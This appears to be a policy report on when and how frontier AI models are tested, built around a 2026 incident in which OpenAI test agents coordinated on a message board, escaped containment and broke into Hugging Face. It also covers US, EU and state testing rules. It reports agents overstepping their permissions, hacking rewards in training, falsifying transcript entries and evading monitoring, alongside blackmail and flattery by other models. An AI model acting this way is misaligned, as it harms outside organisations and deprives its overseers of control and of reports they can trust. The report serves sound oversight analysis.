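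The test itself contributed to the attack. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 are probably impossible, and they made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Mythos Preview had also tried to get round restrictions most often when it lacked something it needed.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that more than 90 percent took part. A few refused, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

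### What the investigators could establish in six days

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models in the attack. They found it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them. They could not question the other model. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though the cases the investigators found were all small trials.

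The agreed scope was also narrow, leaving out how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and what happened after July 13. METR based its figures and its view of the motive on records that the investigators examined themselves. But the main evidence on when the fault arose, and whether OpenAI could have found it sooner, is OpenAI's own account.

### What a release gate could have done

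METR estimates that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the model, and the company never intended to release it.

OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. Quartz (2026) reports that the general release began on July 9. That was the day after the message board appeared and two days before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

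A release gate could not have stopped the internal model, because OpenAI was never going to release it. METR had pointed out this gap in 2025. A gate before internal use would have covered the model, but the behaviour had already begun in training.

GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed its release gate when the attack began, and more testing at that gate might not have revealed the fault. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software, so someone testing the complete product would have seen these attacks much less often. The attack came from versions that OpenAI was running without those protections to find out what protections the models needed.

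OpenAI now plans to test for misbehaviour throughout a model's life, including in models it uses only internally or to help train other models.

### Warnings from May onwards

OpenAI had several opportunities to act before the attack.

| Date | What agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left the first note for other agents, during a training run | – |
| May 26 | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed this and the notes at about this time |
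| June 26 | Gained administrator control of a shared internal service | Responders investigated an alert the next day and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Rebuilt it, and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 8 | Set up a new message board | – |
| July 11–13 | Attacked Hugging Face | – |
| July 19 | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert and began stopping the tests |

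The fault seems to have developed during training. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that contributed to the internal model and found that agents had increasingly probed the computers around them for shortcuts. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. One agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it. Instead, it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward.

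OpenAI already used AI monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. The company believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On June 27, responders traced the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using a message board, but the test continued. The leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know about the board or did not see why it mattered. OpenAI has since reversed the default for the most severe alerts, and now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

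The correction was closer to Royce's redesign than to a small code change. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model and its derivatives. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and rebuilt much of the security around its research. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. If staff had understood in late May what they were seeing, they might have been able to return to an earlier snapshot and fix the training tasks, as Anthropic did in February, losing three days.

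### Anthropic's models on real websites

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, also gained unauthorised access to outside systems that summer, during cybersecurity tests before release. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in one of its tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic found that each of its own incidents involved a single copy of the model, which did not try to work with others or hide what it had done.

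Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers less serious cases. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that should have required a payment or an access token, and bypassed limits on its web-fetching tool. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

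On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the tip never reached detectives because a filter marked it as spam.

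Anthropic told the police on October 7, more than two months after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). In Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police point out that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 nine months earlier, so a test before release was no longer relevant, and the task was unrelated to hacking. A limit on what the model could submit would have helped, as would monitoring that caught the mistake the same day.

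*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. This should prevent most accidents like the one in Philadelphia, where the model could open the page. It is less certain to prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not given its agents direct internet access either. The suspension also makes tests less realistic. A model that can reach only copies of websites may recognise a test more easily, and testers can't see how it handles real websites.

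### When testing causes the harm

The tests Royce describes revealed faults without harming anyone outside the project. A test of an AI agent can reveal a fault by letting the agent do something harmful, and if the test environment isn't secure, that harm can reach people outside the project.

This complicates the earlier calculation of how many samples testers need. If an agent tries to escape in 0.01 percent of runs, the 30,000 independent runs that give testers a 95 percent chance of seeing an attempt also give a 95 percent chance that one takes place. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one attempt in ten succeeds. The chance of at least one escape is then

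1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26 percent

With 3,000 runs, the chance of an escape falls to about 3 percent, but the chance of seeing any attempt also falls, to 26 percent. The risk may grow faster than in this formula, because the runs may not be independent. In July, one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others, and METR thinks the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

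The break-even rule must therefore also count the expected harm to outsiders from testing. In the earlier example, tests that saved an expected $400,000 were worth running for $250,000. If those tests also have a 1 percent chance of doing $20 million of damage to outsiders, the expected damage adds $200,000 to their cost, and they are no longer worth running. Better containment that halves this chance would make them worthwhile again, as long as it costs less than $50,000. A company that ignores harm to outsiders may therefore do too little safe testing and too much dangerous testing.

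Cancelling the tests would not remove the risk. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training, and a company can't develop a model without training it.

### Testing during training, and the problem of containment

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, thinks outside testers should examine models during training instead of just before release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published soon after the attack, quotes him as saying that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He argues that a capable model with bad goals will already do harm before release, during training or in the company's own tests.

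The July attack supports him on when harm can occur. The relevant habits developed over weeks of training, and an outside tester who examined snapshots in May or June might have noticed them. It is less clear that the tester would have achieved more than OpenAI's own staff, who noticed some of the signs. An outsider would have needed someone at OpenAI to listen, or the authority to stop the run.

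Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, replies in the same article that earlier tests, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but none of them solves the underlying problem. He says it is hard for people to build a secure box for something much smarter than they are. If a model can break out of its test environment, testing it in May instead of July only makes the danger arrive sooner.

Chan's point is stronger than his wording suggests, because the July agents did not have to be much smarter than OpenAI's engineers to get out. There were many of them, they kept trying, and they shared what they found. But the box only had to hold long enough for a person to stop the test. Three days passed between the first messages on the new board and the break-in at Hugging Face, which would have been enough time if anyone had been watching.

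Both arguments favour testing how a model tends to behave before testing how much damage it can do. A developer could first run a few agents briefly, with safeguards on and some tasks deliberately impossible, and see whether they stop or start looking for a way out. It would switch the safeguards off and add more agents only if the first agents stopped. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when it let them reason for longer, so short runs should be safer, but they are also more likely to miss the fault. Some of what happened in July needed hundreds of agents working for days, and a developer who wants to see that in a test has to be able to contain it.

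## The US framework for government testing before release

On June 2, 2026, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face, President Trump signed an executive order that invites AI companies to let the government test their most capable models before release. The resulting arrangement comes close to the single late test that Royce warned about.

### What the order covers

The order, EO 14409, appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it, including the part on testing, concerns protecting computer networks from hackers. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies must build a classified set of tests for what the order calls advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

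The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing would be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The same section explicitly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model.

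Thirty days is therefore a maximum, and a developer could offer five days or none. The order also does not require developers to fix any problems the government finds. The law firm WilmerHale concludes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government has no veto and that developers still control when they release a model.

The tests would also miss most of the faults in the earlier cases. Because they measure hacking ability, they would not have detected GPT-4o's flattery or Claude Opus 4's blackmail. They might have shown that OpenAI's models were able to break into Hugging Face, but not that the models would actually do it.

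### From 90 days to 30, and a framework nobody published

A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on May 21, but PBS reports that he cancelled the event because he did not want to get in the way of the American lead in AI. The signed order cut the period to 30 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

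Companies understandably disliked the 90-day review period. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, so a 90-day review would have taken about as long as each model remained the company's newest.

The agencies finished the framework by the start of August, but the White House would not publish it. The order classifies the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The administration reached an agreement in September with a nonprofit that had sued for information, but it was still withholding key documents in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

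According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Employees would have limited access to a model during the review, with a required log of who used it. If this applies to the developer's own staff, it would restrict internal use for up to a month, but they would probably have already used the model for some time before the review.

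Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, instead of early versions. The agencies could have used the order to examine earlier snapshots, because it lets a developer approach the government while a model is still under development.

Keeping the tests secret prevents developers from training models on them, but this doesn't require the government to hide the rules as well. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The paper recommends that federally funded research centres, which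 do not depend on AI companies for money, act as independent assessors. That seems sensible, but it would take up some of the 30 days.

### Why Anthropic withdrew two models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, and well before the framework existed, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. It used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners.

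Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners for defensive work. On the afternoon of June 12, Anthropic received a letter directing it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirms that the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

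The cause seems to have been a report by researchers at Amazon, not the government's own tests before release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of the report and that the researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic thought this was a poor reason for a recall. It found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion. The government's side is harder to judge because, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the national security concern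 in any detail.

Before the release, Anthropic, the US and UK governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards. Outsiders then found the Amazon technique within days, but Anthropic says it got through only to a margin for error, made up of requests that the company deliberately blocks even though they are probably harmless. If so, the government and Anthropic disagreed mainly about what should count as a failure. More testing would not have settled that disagreement, though an agreed standard might have. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They propose to score each way around a safeguard by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in an attack and how hard it is to discover.

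To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers, to recognise the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

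This case offers little support for Royce's claim that late corrections cost more, because the filter would have taken about as much work a month earlier. Finding the problem late did add disruption for people who were already using the models.

### Why GPT-5.6 began with about 20 companies

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26, but only to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Again, a failed test does not seem to have been the reason. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Officials were still building the framework, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

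According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had already had a month to look at GPT-5.6 by then, roughly the 30 days of review that the order describes. About two weeks of limited release followed. The administration approved a wider launch on July 8, and the general release began the next day. Also on July 8, agents in OpenAI's tests, some of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol, set up the message board from which they attacked Hugging Face.

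The harm from the two delays is hard to measure in money. Anthropic's customers lost its newest models for 19 days, and most of OpenAI's customers waited 13 days for GPT-5.6. OpenAI complained that this kind of process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The process did keep Mythos 5 from defenders, since Anthropic had released it only for defensive work. Fable 5 also came back with a lasting drawback, because the new filter more often interrupts harmless coding and debugging.

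Former White House adviser Saif Khan, quoted by PYMNTS, blamed a lack of preparation. He said the government had not hired the experts it needed and was deciding what to approve in an "opaque, almost vibes-based" way. If he is right, some of the delay came from starting late, and a well-staffed agency could avoid it next time.

### The case for a release gate

A release gate still has advantages. A test just before release examines nearly the same model that people will use, whereas Apollo tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Testing this late also lets testers examine the filters and other software around the model.

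Blocking a model's release can still prevent a great deal of harm. It doesn't prevent theft or affect what the model does inside the company, but it keeps the model away from millions of people, some of whom would try to misuse it. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o within days, but the update had already reached most of its users.

Outsiders also have more leverage at this point than at almost any other, because a company with a finished product badly wants to sell it. Anthropic trained and tested its new filter in less than three weeks, and promised government testers earlier access, computing power and help from its staff. An outside tester who found something worrying halfway through a training run would usually have much less leverage.

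However, the order gives the government no power to refuse a release. The government's leverage in June came from export controls and the fear of them, so critics with quite different politics call the system compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both describe it as a de facto licensing regime. The Center's paper accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but warns that a president could use secret rules to hold back one company and favour its competitor. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over another matter. Leverage makes testing an effective check on releases only if officials use it for safety, and outsiders can't verify that without published rules.

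AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, objects to government vetting more generally. It argues that standards should grow out of experience and that licensing tends to protect large companies from new competitors. The first point resembles OpenAI's argument for learning from real use, and it is reasonable when a developer can correct a mistake quickly.

Open-weight models are different because developers lose control of them once they publish the weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). As a hypothetical example of how much this matters, suppose a new model has a 5 percent chance of enabling attacks that do $1 million of damage a day, and a gate has an even chance of detecting this.

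- If the model is closed and the developer blocks the attacks after 10 days, they do $10 million of damage. The gate saves an expected 0.05 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $250,000.
- If the weights are public and attackers use them for two years, the damage is $730 million, and the gate saves an expected $18 million or so.

If the delay costs $1 million, the gate is worth having only for the open-weight model. It would save less in both cases if attackers could easily switch to an equally capable model.

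The US framework covers closed models but not open ones, although Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials were considering adding them. Many open models are probably not capable enough to need such review. Once one is capable enough, a test before release will be the last chance to prevent irreversible harm, and the exemption will be hard to defend.

### What an evaluator can have corrected in 30 days

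The earlier cases give a rough idea of how long different corrections take.

| Correction | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Add a filter | Claude Fable 5 | 18 days, including government tests |
| Return to an earlier snapshot and resume training | Claude Mythos Preview, February 2026 | Three days of training lost |
| Check and repair the training tasks | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About a month |
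| Find out why a model has a bad tendency, then retrain it | Blackmail by Claude Opus 4 | Months of research |
| Repeat pre-training | Any frontier model | Weeks or months, followed by fine-tuning and new tests |

The 30 days have to cover both testing and correction. If the first tests take 12 days and checking the corrected model takes another 8, the developer has 10 days to correct the model. That is probably enough for a filter, new standing instructions or a short round of fine-tuning, and it may be enough to go back to an earlier snapshot if the developer knows which one was sound. These corrections are close to Royce's minor change in the code.

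A fault that needs something like the redesign Royce described cannot be fixed in the time left before release. The developer then has to postpone the release, abandon the model or release it with the fault. A working gate can still protect the public, but it saves the developer very little, because the developer has already paid for nearly all of the training. Ninety days would have left time to repair training tasks and perhaps to investigate a puzzling tendency, but probably not to start again from pre-training.

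A short deadline also makes the wrong correction more likely. Suppose the government finds that a model can provide dangerous information about making weapons. Filtering the training data and retraining could take months. Suppressing the information in the trained model is much quicker, but O'Brien and colleagues found that ordinary tests may not reveal how fragile that correction is. An evaluator with a week left might approve the quicker correction, which would be most dangerous for an open-weight model because anyone can train it further.

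A short testing period limits what testers can find as well as what developers can correct. Testers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, which helps them find rare faults in short tasks. But running more copies doesn't shorten a task that takes an agent a week. In 30 days, testers could run such a task at most four times in a row, with no time left for corrections. The Hugging Face attack and Opus 4's trouble with delusional users both took time to appear.

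Under the order, a developer gives the government access to the model but need not hand over the training records, earlier snapshots or reports from internal monitoring. Those records would help an evaluator decide where to look, which is especially valuable when there is so little time. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but a developer that learns only that its model failed a secret test will struggle to fix the model. Anthropic faced a similar problem on June 12, when it had to work out from spoken evidence what the government was worried about.

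### Models that change after the review

A developer often changes a model after release, so an approval gradually goes out of date. The faulty GPT-4o was an update to a model that had been on the market for months. Fable 5 had a different filter three weeks after its launch. CAISI tested the new safeguards before Fable 5 returned, which shows that a government can review a change that it knows about. But a company that updates a model every few weeks can't wait 30 days each time, so someone has to decide which changes are large enough to need another review. The GPT-4o update probably wouldn't have qualified, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle.

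A model that learned continuously from its use would be harder to review. At present, a model's weights generally stay fixed between updates, so someone can test each version. If the weights changed daily, there would be no fixed version to test. Two customers who started with identical copies could have quite different models after a few months, and the government would have tested neither. Rolling a model back would also erase anything useful it had learned since the earlier version.

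Even a small daily risk would add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each day of learning has a 0.1 percent chance of giving a copy some serious fault. After n days, the chance that it has acquired one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is about 3 percent after 30 days and 31 percent after a year. A test on the day of release would find nothing, however good it was, because the fault would not exist yet. Testers could instead let a copy learn for a while and see what becomes of it, but 30 days of simulated use would reveal little about the second year. They would also have to guess what its users will teach it.

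A milder version of the problem already exists in some AI systems that keep notes or memories from one conversation to the next. The weights stay the same, but the model's behaviour can change as the notes accumulate. A reviewer who always tests a system with an empty memory would probably miss a fault like the one in Anthropic's experimental model with the shared memory file.

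## Laws and company policies that require testing at several stages

The US federal framework calls for one round of testing, shortly before release. The European Union, three US states and the leading developers' own policies call for more, so a large developer in California is no longer expected to test only shortly before release. But the most thorough assessment and the most detailed report to a regulator are still due at release. Before then, companies mostly decide for themselves when to test and how much to tell the government.

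### What the EU's AI Act requires and what its Code adds

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, classed as models with systemic risk. These developers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act doesn't specify how often to test.

The schedule comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary document drafted for the European Commission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. Signing the Code doesn't prove that a developer complies with the AI Act, and a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but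 Meta declined.

| When | What a signatory agrees to do |
|---|---|
| During development | Run lighter evaluations at trigger points that it chooses |
| Before release | Complete a full risk assessment and report it to the EU's AI Office |
| After release | Monitor the model and continue the lighter evaluations |
| Before a material update reaches customers | Repeat the full assessment and update the report |
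| Every six months | Update the report on its most capable models, with some exceptions |
| After a serious incident | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days |

In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. A signatory must also run lighter evaluations during development at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of computing or time, or when it gives the model new tools or new users. These evaluations can be automated and need not meet the same standards. The signatory has to justify its trigger points in its published safety policy, usually called a framework, but the Code does not set a minimum number.

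Under the Code, a signatory may continue to develop, use or release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. A bad result halfway through training should therefore stop the training until the developer has dealt with it, whereas the US framework concerns only release. The Code's weakness is that the developer also writes the criteria for acceptable risk.

After release, a signatory has to gather information about how the model behaves, for example from user complaints, public forums and rewards for people who report flaws. It also has to monitor any product it sells that is built on the model. It has to give some independent evaluators free access, and it may not train on their tests without permission. This restriction should help with the problem that arose with Claude Opus 4, where using tests to guide training made them less trustworthy as evidence.

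The Code lists further fine-tuning among the things that can change a model materially, so the rule on updates could have applied to the April 2025 update to GPT-4o if OpenAI had recognised the change as material. Even then, flattery doesn't clearly belong to any of the four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

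Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, gives a developer two days to report serious damage to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so poor monitoring delays the report as well as the response. OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own models, so a five-day limit would have expired two weeks after the break-in.

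### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. This later deadline applies to GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked some leading developers how they secure their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission can also test a model itself, order a developer to take specific measures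 and impose fines of up to 3 percent of annual revenue. In September, a spokesman said it could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

It is disputed whether these rules apply to a model that is still in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that broke into outside organisations that summer. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. In Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews interviews, the lawyer Barry Scannell says that the Act very clearly does not apply to testing. An unnamed Commission official says "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but adds that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU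 market.

Scannell's argument seems strong for OpenAI's internal research model, which the company never meant to release. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose general release had already begun. If European customers could use it by then, the model was on the market, even though the copies involved in the attack were running in a test.

The official's answer also limits what the Code can do. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, but the Commission apparently won't enforce that promise during testing unless something escapes. Royce wanted the early steps in order to find problems before they spread. If a regulator acts only after an escape, developers have a reason to contain their tests well, which matters a great deal after July, but little reason to run more of them.

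The AI Office is also small. Its unit responsible for evaluations has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office had found the documents supplied voluntarily by OpenAI and Anthropic to be insufficient, and that it was asking, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. As of mid-October, no finding against either company had been reported.

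### Three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both place their main duties on large developers of frontier models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared the two laws in January 2026 and found them nearly identical on internal use.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
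| Internal use | Review risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company; send the state a confidential summary of the risks every three months | The same |
| Release | Publish a report before giving a new model to outsiders | The same |
| Serious safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
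| Registration with the state | None | Before developing or operating a frontier model there, renewed every two years |
| Independent audit | None | None |

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It mainly adds an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes this as the first such requirement in any state. A yearly audit is too infrequent to catch a fault in a model that its developer replaces after three months, but it could show whether the developer ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. Neither California nor New York has a way to check this.

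None of these laws sets a timetable for testing snapshots. California and New York require each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades human oversight. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to test "regularly" than a promise to test every three months.

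### Why internal use may have no first day

Applying the California and New York laws requires knowing when extensive internal use of a model begins, but neither law defines "extensive". The word could refer to how many employees use the model, how long they have used it, how much of the company's work depends on it or which systems it can access.

Kwon and Casper argue that a better definition would solve only part of the problem, because there may be no single event to define. A release happens on the day customers get access, but use inside a company can grow gradually. A researcher may try a snapshot on a few coding problems, a colleague may connect it to the company's code, and a month later several teams may rely on it. Meanwhile, the company may be using their work to train the model further, so the same activity is both development and use. The company may also make several versions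 of the model for different teams and have assessed only one of them.

The AI Act is similarly unclear. It applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use", and it treats a general-purpose model inside such a system as if it were on the market. Kwon and Casper think the Act would therefore cover most models that do real work inside a company in the EU. If they are right, a signatory's full assessment may be due when that work begins, well before the public release. However, nobody has tested this reading. For a model that a company never releases, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a general framework and incident reports, instead of the detailed report that comes with a product.

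Regular reviews don't fully solve the problem either. A company might assess a model in January, then fine-tune it every day in February and give it new tools. By March it could be much more capable. The next quarterly summary would cover it, but the state receives only the summary, not the test results behind it. The Hugging Face attack began three days after agents set up their message board, so even a monthly review could easily have missed the whole episode.

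The alternative is to require a new assessment after any material change, as the Code does. This fails if a company judges each small change separately. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's score on some dangerous ability rises by 3 percent each week, and that the company counts a rise of 20 percent as material. If it compares each version with the previous week's, it will never see a material change. After 13 weeks, however, the score will have risen by

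1.03¹³ − 1 ≈ 47 percent

If the company instead compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, the total rise will cross the threshold in the seventh week, when it reaches 23 percent. A rule could require that comparison without defining when internal use starts. But the rule would work only if the company had chosen a test that can detect the change and someone outside the company could check the scores.

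A company can also set a definite first day of internal use, as Anthropic did with its 24-hour test of Claude Mythos Preview. A law could similarly tie the assessment to when a model first gets certain permissions, such as permission to change the company's main code or start a training run. Those events leave records and are more directly related to the danger than the number of employees who have tried the model.

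### What the companies promise

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, published scores for the frameworks of 12 companies, using 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, and a young industry was likely to score badly on criteria from industries like nuclear power. More worryingly, the researchers found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

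OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both changed their policies on when to test. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, promised new tests whenever effective computing power, a measure that also accounts for better training methods, more than doubled. The April 2025 version instead listed events that call for an assessment, including the release of a frontier model, a significant change to how people can use it, and internal use of an agent that substantially advances what AI can do. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for a test with every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Later versions dropped those numbers, but in September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

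Both companies gave up a schedule that outsiders could in principle check, and began to cover some internal use. This may not be worse overall, because a fixed amount of computing is a poor guide to when to test if a model improves mainly through better tools or more time to think. But either company could have kept the schedule as a minimum and added the other occasions for testing.

In 2025, Anthropic's policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. The company overhauled the policy in February 2026, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and now promises a risk report every three to six months. In the same February it introduced a test before internal use of Mythos Preview, so its testing practice became stricter even though it had weakened some of its promises.

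Under its framework of February 2025, Meta tracks a model's performance during development to decide when to run further evaluations. If a model reaches the second-highest risk level, Meta keeps it within a core research team. At the highest level, Meta stops development and limits access to a few experts. In effect, wider internal use depends on the results, which is only partly the case under the state laws.

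OpenAI's framework arguably already called for assessing the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because the model was an advanced agent for internal use. An assessment alone would not have prevented the harm, because the attack happened during an evaluation.

### One model from training to its first update

Suppose a large Californian developer has signed the EU's Code and does business in New York and Illinois. It starts training a model in January 2027, when all three state laws are in force.

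| Date in 2027 | Event | EU Code | State laws in California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Training begins | Lighter evaluations at the company's own trigger points | The company's general framework applies |
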